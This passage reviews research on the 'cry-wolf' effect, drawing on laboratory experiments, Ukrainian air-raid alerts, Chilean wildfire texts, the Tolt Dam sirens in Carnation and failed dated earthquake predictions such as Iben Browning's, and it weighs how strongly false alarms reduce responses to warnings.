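Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied how false alarms affect fear. He warned volunteers three times over three minutes that a shock was coming. Some then learned that the shock was cancelled, and later faced a new threat. He counted it as a false alarm effect if the cancellation left them calmer the second time. He described the effects as relatively strong and reliable across a series of experiments that varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves.

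Fear is an imperfect measure of belief, because people can become less afraid while still believing a warning. In an earlier experiment, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock* (Hess and Breznitz, 1971), 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also had to do a second stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then showed less fear of the shock, although they had no reason to think it less likely.

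False alarms may also affect fear and action differently, and Breznitz tried to separate the two effects. In some experiments, volunteers could take a protective action at any time before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. He then used the instructions to change how long people had to decide. If people outside the laboratory also decide at the first warning, later and more urgent warnings may come too late to persuade those who have already discounted it.

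### Salting the roads

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, used a business decision instead of a shock. LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the fullest account. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads ice-free. Each night they saw a forecast of the low temperature and chose whether to salt the roads.

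In an early version, a computer aid recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those nights stayed above freezing. The experimenters explained to students that following the aid's advice was the most profitable choice in the long run, but students gave up on it after an average of three nights.

LeClerc suspected a cry-wolf effect and designed an experiment to test for one. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The money was fictional, but students who did well won a few real dollars. LeClerc analysed 354 of the 388 participants, leaving out those who salted every night or whose temperature estimates were far from everyone else's. Four groups had aids that recommended salting at different probabilities of a freeze. All four saw the same 60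 nights, 18 of which froze.

| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations | False alarms | FAR | Freezes it missed | Final balance if obeyed every night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a freeze | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $0 |

Half of the students in each group also saw the probability of a freeze. LeClerc measured trust on a scale from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares how often a student's choices matched the aid's advice with how often the choices of a control group without the aid matched it. A score of 1.00 means the aid made no difference, and a higher score means the student's choices matched the advice more often than the control group's did. The cost is the expected average cost per night of a student's choices, regardless of the weather that followed.

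| Aid recommends salting at | Trust: advice only / with probability | Compliance: advice only / with probability | Cost per night: advice only / with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 | $1,084 / $1,028 |
| 20% | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 | $1,050 / $991 |
| 30% | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 | $1,033 / $994 |
| 40% | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 | $1,042 / $997 |

Across both versions of the forecast, compliance rose from 1.05 to 1.16 when the FAR fell from 68% to 64%, stayed at 1.16 when the FAR was 60%, and dropped to 1.00 when it was 53%. LeClerc tentatively attributes the drop to missed freezes, since the 40% aid failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 nights when it froze. Trust kept rising, but by less than half a point, from 2.33 to 2.76. Students trusted the 40% aid as much as any other, although anyone who obeyed it would have finished with nothing.

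LeClerc and Joslyn published the results in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

The experiment's best evidence for a cry-wolf effect is the gap between the 10% and 20% groups, but distrust isn't the only possible explanation. The 10% aid recommended salting on eleven extra nights when the chance of a freeze was too low to justify the expense, so students who ignored it on those nights chose sensibly. The 10% group's decisions also cost $37 a night more than the 20% group's, but following the 10% aid exactly would cost $43 a night more than following the 20% aid exactly. Students could have trusted both aids equally and still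 produced that gap in cost.

### Why a probability helped more

Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters might get more people to comply by warning only at higher probabilities. LeClerc compared this with simply stating the probability, using the group with the 20% aid and no probabilities as the baseline. Raising the threshold to 30% saved a statistically insignificant $16 a night and left compliance unchanged. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59 a night and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference was only marginally significant.

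Even so, the students did poorly at the task. Following the 20% aid's advice every night would have cost $920 on average. With the advice alone, students' choices cost $1,050, more than the $1,000 they would have paid by salting every night. Adding the probability closed a little under half of the gap between $1,050 and $920.

An unexplained recommendation to salt looks like a mistake when the night stays warm. If it comes with a 25% chance of a freeze, the student should expect a warm night three times in four. With the probability, people can also tell strong recommendations from marginal ones, whereas a higher threshold removes the marginal ones. A cautious manager would want to know about a 25% chance of ice, which the 30% aid did not distinguish from a 10% chance.

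Giving people a probability can also make them less likely to act. In the earlier salting experiments, where a freeze on an unsalted road cost $6,000, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. When the chance was 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature. A one-in-five chance seems to have struck them as small. This is a serious drawback for warnings of rare disasters, where the accurate probability is often low even when people should act.

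*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment with a similar game, with results more favourable to probabilities. Firm recommendations worked better when the right choice was to carry on as normal, but probabilities were better at getting people to take protective action. Firm recommendations to act implied more certainty than the forecast had, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each. The researchers then tried explaining how the risk determined the recommendation without stating the risk, and found little evidence that this could replace the number.

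### Too many warnings or too few

In the salting experiment, a group with fewer false alarms always had more missed freezes, so LeClerc couldn't tell which of the two had changed students' behaviour. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) separated the two effects in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online for a game of ten seasons. In each season a player had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the climate turned extreme. The player saw a forecast that gave a probability, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then named the highest price they would pay for full protection. Players were paid for one season, which the computer picked at random at the end.

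Players didn't know how good their forecasts were. A third had accurate forecasts, with a false alarm ratio (FAR) of about 25%. Another third had a system that often reported a low risk as a high one. They got a false alarm in 48% of seasons and a correct warning in 35%, which is a FAR of about 58%. The last third had a system that often reported a high risk as a low one, and 47% of their seasons were missed events. In the tenth season everyone received a true forecast, and the researchers compared what people offered to pay.

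| Forecasts in seasons 1 to 9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

After many false alarms, people offered 25 fewer points when they saw a warning, a drop of about 8%. The researchers call this effect small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect, up to about one standard deviation. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more when the stated probability was higher.

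A careful learner would have reacted far more strongly to the false alarms. In the system with many false alarms, an extreme season followed only about 43% of warnings, compared with 72% in the accurate system. A risk-neutral player who knew those rates would have offered roughly 215 points after a warning from the first system and 360 after one from the second, a gap of 145 points instead of the 25 observed. Nine seasons are too few to learn the rates exactly, and people who dislike risk would offer more in either case. Even so, the players seem to have lowered their offers much less than the false alarms warranted.

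False alarms early in the game lowered the final offer about as much as recent ones did. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, too, students who first received a run of poor forecasts didn't regain trust when the forecasts improved. By contrast, the most recent missed events had the largest effect.

Missed events also made people more cautious. Players who had lived through many offered more for protection whether or not there was a warning, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected them to pay less attention to warnings. These players trusted their forecasts less, but they had learned that the system understated the danger, which is a reason to take more care. In the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, by contrast, less trust went with a weaker intended response. Trust scores are therefore a poor guide to what people will do unless researchers also know which kind of error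 lowered trust.

Japanese research on evacuation found a similar effect for missed events. Kotani and colleagues describe a survey in which Okumura and others asked Hiroshima residents, after deadly landslides in 1999, how they would react to hypothetical evacuation advice. Residents rated their risk of harm lower after a false advisory, and higher after a correct one or a missed event. The higher they rated the risk, the more willing they were to evacuate.

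Kotani and colleagues also summarise an experiment, published by Oikawa and Katada in 2016, on the Japanese government's 2014 guidelines, which told local authorities to issue evacuation advice as early as possible without worrying about false alarms. Oikawa and Katada compared frequent advice, meant to avoid missing any event, with sparing advice, meant to avoid false alarms. At first, frequent advice raised evacuation and sparing advice lowered it, but over time both strategies lost much of their effect. People used to frequent advice also took its absence as a sign that they could safely stay. This is dangerous because even an office that warns at the slightest chance of a flood will sometimes miss one. The choices in this experiment were also hypothetical, and nobody has tested the result in a real disaster.

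### Answering only some of the alarms

Engineers study the cry-wolf effect because pilots and control-room operators work with alarms that are often false. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students work on a task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. The rest answered all or none. Making the alarms more urgent or the main task easier changed the response rate only modestly.

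Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, the operator can't tell which, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering three in four at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Under the cost-loss rule, the operator should answer all of the alarms or none, depending on the stakes. Matching can be disastrous when a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted response. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers one in four at random ignores three-quarters of the real emergencies.

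*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examines what happens when people can check whether an alarm is true. In its four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also doing other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, so the FAR ranged from 90% down to 10%. The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm, and were paid €7 plus up to €8 for good performance. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most students left a substantial number of alarms unanswered.

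In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data before they answered, though this took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, even though checking took more effort, but in the fourth the extra effort did make a difference. People had mostly learned from false alarms to doubt the alarm, and people who doubt an alarm will still respond to a real emergency if they can check and have time to do so.

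Manzey and colleagues also report that participants in an experiment by Getty and others responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but markedly more slowly at 25%. That fits the southeastern surveys, where many people said a false alarm would make them look for more information before acting. In the laboratory, being able to check alarms improved people's response to them. There is time for that kind of checking before a hurricane, but there may not be before a tornado.

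Knowing why an alarm went off may also help. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people who could recognise the cause of a false alarm tolerated false alarms better.

### Two weeks with a fire app

von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025), in *Check or reject?*, took the question out of the laboratory by having people use a fire-warning app on their phones for two weeks. In the first of two trials, 265 people used the app and answered questionnaires as they went. False alarms significantly lowered their trust in the app, how trustworthy they thought it was, their motivation and their intention to keep using it. Making people feel that responsibility was shared with others had no negative effect.

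In the second trial, 58 people used the app after a fire safety training, and the researchers watched and interviewed them on site after false alarms. The training raised motivation, but adding game-like features to the app did not. Losing users matters more for an app than for a siren, because people who delete the app will not receive the next warning. But people can easily form an intention to stop using a trial app, and these participants had known the app for only a few days.

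### When the unlikely happens

Listeners may also think forecasters who state probabilities were wrong whenever the outcome is surprising. In experiments published in 2019, Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and colleagues told people that an expert had forecast an outcome as unlikely, and then that it had happened. They varied whether the forecast was in words, in numbers or in both. The expert lost the least credibility when the forecast was purely numerical, and a range of percentages worked as well as a single figure.

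Jenkins and Harris later explained this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds wrong if the event happens. "A 20% chance" sounds less wrong because it draws attention to the event happening, although it means much the same. If this explanation is right, using numbers should help a forecaster less when an event they called likely fails to occur, because "likely" and "an 80% chance" both draw attention to the event happening.

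LeClerc's students responded better to false alarms when they were given a probability, but those probabilities ran from 8% to 51%, and the alternative was a flat instruction to salt the roads. A forecaster who has said an event will probably not happen is well protected from blame when it doesn't, but one who has said 80% is much less protected.

### Why the laboratory shows the effect more clearly

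The cry-wolf effect is easier to find in the laboratory than on the Carolina coast or in the southeastern surveys. It can be very large in experiments where people respond to alarms, but it is small in the weather experiments. Raising the false alarm ratio from about 25% to 58% cut what people would pay for protection by 8%, and trust changed by less than half a point among students deciding whether to salt roads. Experiments therefore show the effect more clearly, but the effect they find is not always larger. Several features of their design help explain this.

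Participants in these experiments learn at once whether each warning was right. Each student given the 10% aid in the salting experiment saw 56 recommendations and their outcomes in one sitting. Residents of the southeastern counties had about a dozen tornado warnings in five years, and their impressions of how often warnings were false bore no relation to the official FAR, so they could hardly have reacted to it as the students did.

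The volunteers also have only one source of information. Students in the salting experiment couldn't ring a neighbour or look out of the window, and the first group in Manzey and colleagues' experiments couldn't check the machine. The effect shrank when people could check. This is the best experimental evidence for why it is so weak among hurricane evacuees, who can watch the storm on television for days.

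Low stakes make people readier to ignore a warning. Salting cost a fifth of the penalty, so a modest loss of trust was enough to make a student risk not salting. The shocks in Breznitz's experiments were real, but nobody feared dying from them. Sheltering from a tornado is a much smaller burden relative to the harm it can prevent, so a modest loss of trust need not stop a family from doing it. This difference explains much less for hurricanes, because evacuating is expensive.

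Other features of the laboratory probably make the effect look smaller than it would be in real life. Players spent about ten minutes on the seasons game, and their pay depended on staying attentive, so they had no chance to get bored or lose the habit of responding. False alarms from early seasons still affected them at the end of the game, but that was only minutes later. Only a much longer trial could show whether a false siren in April still affects a household the following spring.

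## Is it the error or the repetition that dulls response?

Every false alarm is also one more alarm, so if a town's residents stop responding after fifty false alarms, either the errors or the repetition could be the cause. The residents may have stopped believing the warnings, which is the cry-wolf effect. Or they may have alert fatigue, a fall in response caused by the number of alerts, whether or not they were correct. Officials need to know which it is, because better forecasting would help with disbelief but not with fatigue from accurate alerts.

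Tornado and hurricane studies can't easily separate the effects of error and repetition, partly because the warnings are too rare. A dozen tornado warnings in five years are unlikely to exhaust anyone, whereas air raids can bring that many alerts in a few days.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government supported the development of Air Alert, a phone app that sounds when an attack threatens the user's region. Sirens and social media carry the same alerts. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) measured the response with location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of the country's phones. The data came from other apps, so they also covered people who had never installed Air Alert.

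The researchers tracked how far phones moved, minute by minute, from ten minutes before to thirty minutes after each of 3,256 alerts between mid-March and the end of September 2022. Movement was steady before an alert and jumped as soon as it went out, as people hurried to shelter. The jump was much smaller from July to September than in the spring.

People who move less may still be sheltering, so Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline.

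| Possible reason for less movement | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People sheltered underground close by | Changes in the phones' altitude | Phones moved downwards after alerts early in the war, but hardly at all later |
| People stayed at home with two walls between them and the street, as the government advised | Phones away from home, or already on the move | Almost the same decline |
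| People learned that alerts were often false | Alerts in places with more or fewer recent false alerts | Similar decline in both |
| People tired of alerts | Alerts in places with more or less time under alert in the previous 21 days | Same response at first, then a larger decline where people had spent longer under alert |

People who received more accurate alerts did not keep responding for longer, as they should have if people had been reacting to errors. This is the best evidence that repetition alone can reduce response. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause.

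That conclusion goes further than the comparisons allow. They used accuracy over the previous 14, 7 or 3 days, but people may form their opinion of alerts over months. An alert also covers a whole region, so one that counts as correct because a missile hit a town 60 miles away may still look like a false alarm to most people who sheltered. Both groups could have learned that the danger to any one person was lower than they had feared in March.

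Time under alert has the same problem, because people who have sat through more alerts have also seen more evidence that alerts usually end without harm. Sheltering for several hours a day also means losing more sleep and work. Under the cost-loss rule, a careful person would respond less for either reason, even without psychological fatigue. The extra decline among people with long exposure was also modest, described in the paper's discussion as only "marginally greater".

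On some days, mostly around public commemorations such as Victory Day and Independence Day, the government also sent nationwide alerts about highly credible intelligence. People responded about 50% more strongly to local air-raid alerts on those days than to similar alerts in the same months. They seem to have been saving their effort for the alerts they thought most dangerous, since people who had simply become numb would not have reacted this way. However, holidays also change where people are and how far they have to go to reach shelter.

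The decline in response probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues used the early months to estimate how much casualties fell when people moved more after an alert, then applied that relationship to the whole period. They calculate that if no one had responded to alerts, there would have been 1,269 to 1,617 more civilian casualties, or 35% to 45% more than occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months might not have happened. These estimates assume that the early link between movement and casualties was causal and still held after the fighting and the weapons changed.

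Interviewees in Britain also blamed the volume of messages for people not following the rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, alert fatigue was one of six reasons they gave. But they complained that the rules kept changing and they couldn't keep up, which is closer to confusion than to boredom.

### Wildfire texts in Valparaíso

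Wildfires killed 137 people in Chile's Valparaíso region in February 2024. Over two days, the government sent phone alerts naming the places to evacuate. In *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 580,000 devices on one network connected to each phone tower every 15 minutes, and compared the counts with those from the same days of the previous week.

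The first alert went out at 16:45 on 2 February, and within an hour and a half connections had fallen by more than 80% in some areas. The next morning's first alert had no visible effect. Elejalde and colleagues used a model to estimate the immediate change at cell towers. They found a large drop at both warned and unwarned towers on the first day, but almost none at unwarned towers and only a small change at warned ones on the second. They suggest alert fatigue as the reason.

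Another possible explanation is that everyone able to leave had already gone. The phone data count against the simplest version of this, because the affected areas weren't empty. Connections were back to normal by about one in the morning and 20% to 40% above normal on the second day. But the data don't show whose phones these were. Some may have belonged to emergency workers, journalists or relatives, and the residents most ready to leave may have stayed away.

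Repeated messages can't be the whole explanation either, because communities that received their first warning on the second day also reacted less than those warned on the first. By then, their residents had known about the fires for a day, and many had perhaps already decided whether to leave.

The bigger difficulty is that alerts may not have been the main cause of the collapse on the first day. The study counts a tower as warned if it stands within 5 km of a place named in an alert. By 18:00 on the first day, connections had at least halved at 82% to 95% of towers, depending on the income of the area, but alerts had covered only two of the 116 towers that the study eventually counts as warned. Most of the others received their first warning at 18:30 or later.

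Unwarned towers also lost most of their connections, falling at the low point to roughly 10% to 36% of their normal number, depending on local income. Those towers served most of a region with 1.8 million people, so if evacuation had caused the drop, something like a million people would have left within about two hours. A power or phone network failure is a likelier cause of much of the drop. Elejalde and colleagues acknowledge that network damage or congestion could have contributed, and rely on the comparison with unwarned towers to correct for it. That would work only if the failure had affected warned and unwarned towers equally, but fire was more likely to damage the towers near it.

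The researchers also report that their model explained 29% to 43% of the variation in connections on the first day and about 3% on the second. They treat this as evidence of fatigue, but a model of a sudden drop will always explain little on a day without one, whatever the reason. The Valparaíso data therefore show that people didn't react to the second day's alerts as they seemed to react to the first day's, but they can't show that the earlier messages were the cause.

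### The sirens of Carnation

Carnation, Washington, had both error and repetition. The Tolt Dam sirens there gave eight false alarms between 2020 and 2024, and they had also sounded a test every Wednesday at noon for decades. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) attributes the false alarms to computer problems, water in equipment, a short circuit, human error and a display panel that operators couldn't read.

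Residents believed the first false alarm, in July 2020, and jammed the roads. The response to later alarms seems to have collapsed. Jim Ribail, Carnation's mayor, told the Valley Record (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025) that he drove to the official evacuation site during three of the false alarms, "and no one showed up." A resident told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that people now waited at home to see whether an alarm was real. Another told Nautilus that she would still panic but would wait, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

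Some people still responded. KING 5's *Carnation residents frustrated after another false alarm from Tolt River Dam* describes a woman who gathered up her dogs, her cat and her brother's ashes during the false alarm of March 2024. FOX 13's *Carnation evacuated by another false alarm from Tolt River Dam* quotes a resident whose first thought was that the same alarm wasn't real. Nobody counted how many people left each time, and an empty evacuation site doesn't prove that everyone stayed home, since people could have driven out of the valley.

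Even so, Carnation allows an unusual comparison between repetition and error. By 2020 the town had heard well over a thousand tests over several decades, and residents still ran for their cars when the siren sounded at the wrong time, presumably because a siren at noon on a Wednesday never meant danger. A handful of false alarms over the next four years then dulled their response. Federal regulators nevertheless blamed the combination of frequent tests and false alarms, and the review agreed that weekly testing reduced trust. The tests may have done more harm after 2020, when some residents found the sound itself distressing.

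Residents had good reason to doubt the siren. The review puts the chance of the dam failing at 1 in 10,000 per year, while the siren was giving about two false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. Under the cost-loss rule, someone who would certainly die by staying, and who values their life at $10 million, should still leave if leaving costs less than $500. For most people it does, but checking first is even cheaper, and they would have time to check because a flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town.

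Waiting is reasonable only if people can find out quickly whether the alarm is real. In 2020 Carnation's officials couldn't, and the siren sounded for 38 minutes, about two-fifths of the time the town would have had if the dam had failed. Neither Carnation nor Seattle, which owns the dam, has a full study of how long an evacuation would take.

Seattle turned the sirens off in 2024. The reviewers recommended removing or simplifying them, with live tests only once or twice a year. Carnation wanted to keep them, and Seattle reconnected them in November 2025. According to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready*, the weekly tests have ended, and the one audible test each year comes with an evacuation drill. Seattle also agreed to pay the town $500,000, part of which will fund an evacuation study.

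### Turning the alerts off

People can't turn off a siren, but they can turn off many of the emergency alerts on their phones, and somebody who does so because of one kind of alert will miss others. Nautilus reports that US authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts, messages that reach phones in a chosen area, in the system's first decade. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, worries that someone who gets too many missing-person alerts will opt out and then miss a tornado warning.

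The risk is hard to manage because many agencies share the system and set their own thresholds for using it. A police department that sends a doubtful alert gets all the benefit if the alert works, while weather forecasters lose part of their audience if people opt out. Departments therefore have an incentive to send too many alerts, even if each one seems justified to the sender.

Sutton's warning doesn't show how many people have opted out, or why. The closest evidence is the two-week trial of a fire app in which false alarms lowered people's intention to keep using it. The Ukrainian data might also reflect some opting out, because a person who had turned off Air Alert would be counted as no longer responding. If many people did that, some of the apparent fatigue would be a failure to hear the alert, and more persuasive messages sent through the same app wouldn't reach them.

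### Explaining the false alarm afterwards

Warning specialists often advise agencies to explain a false alarm promptly, on the theory that people will forgive an error they understand. Brenda Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, claims that if the public understands why a false alarm happened, response to the next warning will usually not decrease. It also distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and suggests that giving people information after the event can make them more willing to accept even repeated ones.

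The note gives no source for the claim about response and describes no test of it. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* repeats the advice, citing earlier work, but doesn't test it. Watanabe and colleagues recommended explanations for Japanese flood warnings without testing them. The closest experimental support is the research on driver warnings that LeClerc cites, but a driver can see the harmless object that set off the alarm. The advice is plausible and easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak.

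Whether an explanation helps should depend on the cause it gives. If listeners learn that the storm weakened in the last ten minutes, as many do, they have little reason to think less of the warning office, because even a good one would have warned them. But if they learn that somebody forgot to disconnect the sirens, they know that the next alarm could easily be another mistake. Seattle's water utility gave the second kind of explanation after the false alarm of March 2024. According to the Valley Record, the utility said that a contractor's employee had failed to turn off the siren communications before working on the system remotely, and the contractor apologised.

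Ribail complained, in Living Snoqualmie's *Seattle’s Evacuation Alarm Causes Carnation Residents to Panic*, that officials had told Carnation after every false alarm that fixing the system was a priority, but the false alarms continued. Explaining a failure without fixing it can make matters worse, because it gives people a specific reason to expect another.

Washington's coast recently had a false tsunami alarm. On 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Alaska's Aleutian Islands led the National Weather Service to issue a tsunami warning for that area. Staff at Washington's Emergency Management Division saw the warning and set off sirens along their own coast, which was never under threat. According to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026), people evacuated, and a city councillor in Ilwaco heard of gridlock and minor collisions. By the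 next morning, the agency had accepted responsibility, explained that staff had acted before they fully understood the warning, and promised a review.

The councillor fears that residents won't trust the next siren. Nobody knows whether the quick explanation helped, and one town's response to the next siren wouldn't settle it, because every town on the coast could read the same explanation, leaving none for comparison. A proper test would send an explanation to randomly chosen households, then compare the share of them who took part in the next drill or responded to the next real alert with the share among the other households.

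## What happens when a disaster is predicted for a date and does not come?

A siren that sounds by mistake upsets a town for an afternoon. When someone predicts a disaster for a particular day months ahead, people have time to argue about it and prepare, and on the day everyone can see whether it came. A missed AGI date is more like this than like a tornado warning, because it also involves one prominent prediction, a long wait and a public deadline.

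Turner, Nigg and colleagues (1980), in *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California*, distinguished a prediction's lead time, which is how long people have before the danger begins, from its time window, which is how long after that the event could still occur. A tornado warning has minutes of lead time and a window of about half an hour, while a dated prediction may have a lead time of a year or more. Listeners often confuse the two periods. When a seismologist warned in April 1976 that an earthquake could strike Los Angeles at any time in the next twelve months, many people thought it would come in April 1977.

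### Iben Browning and the New Madrid fault

Iben Browning, a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology, said there was a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. He had a $225-a-year newsletter and a loyal following among farmers' groups and investors. A series of great earthquakes had struck the area in the winter of 1811–12. Browning's theory was that tides strain solid rock, and that an unusually strong tide can set off a fault already close to breaking. He believed that tides follow a 179-year cycle, so the tides of 1811 would recur in 1990.

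*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann et al., 1993) traces the predicted date to a handwritten table from 1985, which listed it among about half a dozen dangerous times for the whole world. Browning tied the date to the Memphis area at a business seminar in 1988, and newspapers reported the prediction in November 1989. Nearly all seismologists rejected it, as did a working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which reviews such claims for the US government. One supporter, David Stewart of Southeast Missouri State University, called Browning perhaps the most intelligent person he had ever met, and a company selling videos of Browning used the remark in its advertisements.

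The press gave the prediction far more coverage than it gave the critics. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* reports that The Commercial Appeal of Memphis ran a daily series, "Quake Watch", with its own logo and a disclaimer that experts had discounted the prediction. Jim Paxton, editor of The Paducah Sun in Kentucky, stopped printing earthquake news in November because he thought the media had helped create the hysteria. On the predicted date, about 30 television and radio vans were in New Madrid, and reporters interviewed each other.

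Many people acted on the prediction. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies, schools closed, and up to 40,000 of the state's students stayed at home on 3 December. A St Louis chapter of the Red Cross almost ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides, and the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held drills. Some of these preparations were still useful after the date passed. The New Madrid fault is a real danger, and an insurance policy bought because of a bad prediction would still cover an earthquake the following spring.

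The predicted earthquake did not come. The US Geological Survey recorded none of magnitude 6 or more anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

How badly that should have damaged Browning depends on which of his statements a listener had heard. Take someone who thought there was a one in five chance that the theory was right, and who otherwise expected no earthquake. After a missed 50% forecast, the belief falls to

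(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%.

But Browning had also given odds of about 50% for a great earthquake in Tokyo and for one on the Hayward fault in California. Stewart reported the chance of at least one of the three as 87%, about the same as getting at least one head in three coin tosses. After none of the three earthquakes came, the same listener should be down to about 3%. Stewart also reported that Browning was virtually certain of some major earthquake between 30° and 60° north, and two weeks without one would disprove that claim.

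### Did people in the Midwest stop listening?

In *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis* (1998), Atwood and Major questioned the same panel of people over time to test how they responded when a predicted earthquake did not come. After the date had passed, 46.7% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, 16.7% said they would pay more, and the other 36.6% gave neither answer. Atwood and Major concluded that cancelling a threat produces a false alarm effect outside the laboratory, as it had in Breznitz's experiments with electric shocks. Mileti, Bandy and colleagues summarise the paper in *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (2006).

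This is one of the clearest results in favour of the cry-wolf effect. Far fewer people in the Denver flood survey expected to lose confidence, but they were imagining false alarms from official forecasters. The Midwesterners had just experienced a real false alarm, from a man whom seismologists had spent months rejecting. For many of the 46.7%, paying less attention to the next such prediction would be sensible.

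The harm would come if people also discounted the USGS. A question about "a future earthquake prediction" doesn't separate the USGS from other forecasters, and it measures how people expect to respond, not what they later did. Mileti and colleagues' entry for the paper nevertheless lists, as a causal finding, that people who have been through cancelled warnings are less likely to believe and respond to warnings. That goes well beyond what the panel can show, especially since everyone in it had been through the same failed prediction, which left no comparison group.

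Atwood and Major also found that the news media contributed substantially to the false alarm effect but were not blamed for it. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, reported that some people rated earthquake news as more believable afterwards, some as less believable, and others the same. An average would have hidden most of these changes.

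State Farm received about 2,000 insurance applications a day in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. This drop may not be a cry-wolf effect, since most people who wanted the cover had presumably just bought it. Spence and colleagues also give no figure for an ordinary day before Browning's prediction to compare with.

The Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) described a study by the sociologist John Farley, which found that by 1998 the region's residents were no longer much worried about a major earthquake. They may have worried just as little in 1988. Eight quiet years would calm most people even without a failed prediction.

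### Forgotten predictions in Los Angeles and Japan

Los Angeles had three earthquake alarms in 1976. In February newspapers reported that the ground had risen over a large area near Palmdale, along about 100 miles of the San Andreas fault. Scientists called this the Uplift and could not say whether it meant an earthquake was coming. In April James Whitcomb of the California Institute of Technology announced that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 might strike within a year. He described this as the test of a hypothesis and withdrew it in December. In November Henry Minturn, who called himself a geophysicist but was unknown to geophysicists, forecast on the radio that an earthquake would hit Los Angeles on 20 December. The earthquake did not come, and most of the media stopped mentioning Minturn.

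Turner and colleagues surveyed Los Angeles County in early 1977 and four more times up to late 1978. They interviewed 500 new people in each later round and re-interviewed some earlier respondents. In the first survey, 43.4% said a damaging earthquake would definitely or probably happen within a year, but none did.

Expectation of an earthquake fell, and so did fear of earthquakes and support for publishing uncertain predictions. Nearly all of the fall came in the first few months, and answers then stayed roughly level as the deadline passed. If disappointment had caused the fall, most of it should have come around the deadline. The share who answered "don't know" to the question about the next year rose throughout, and Turner and colleagues suggest that this growing uncertainty may be the truer false alarm effect.

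They then looked at the people who should have been most disillusioned if the theory were right, such as those who distrusted scientists and officials, had little attachment to the community, or had no experience of earthquakes. They ran seven such comparisons on four outcomes, and none supported the theory. In the last survey they also asked whether people remembered a prediction that had failed or that its author had withdrawn.

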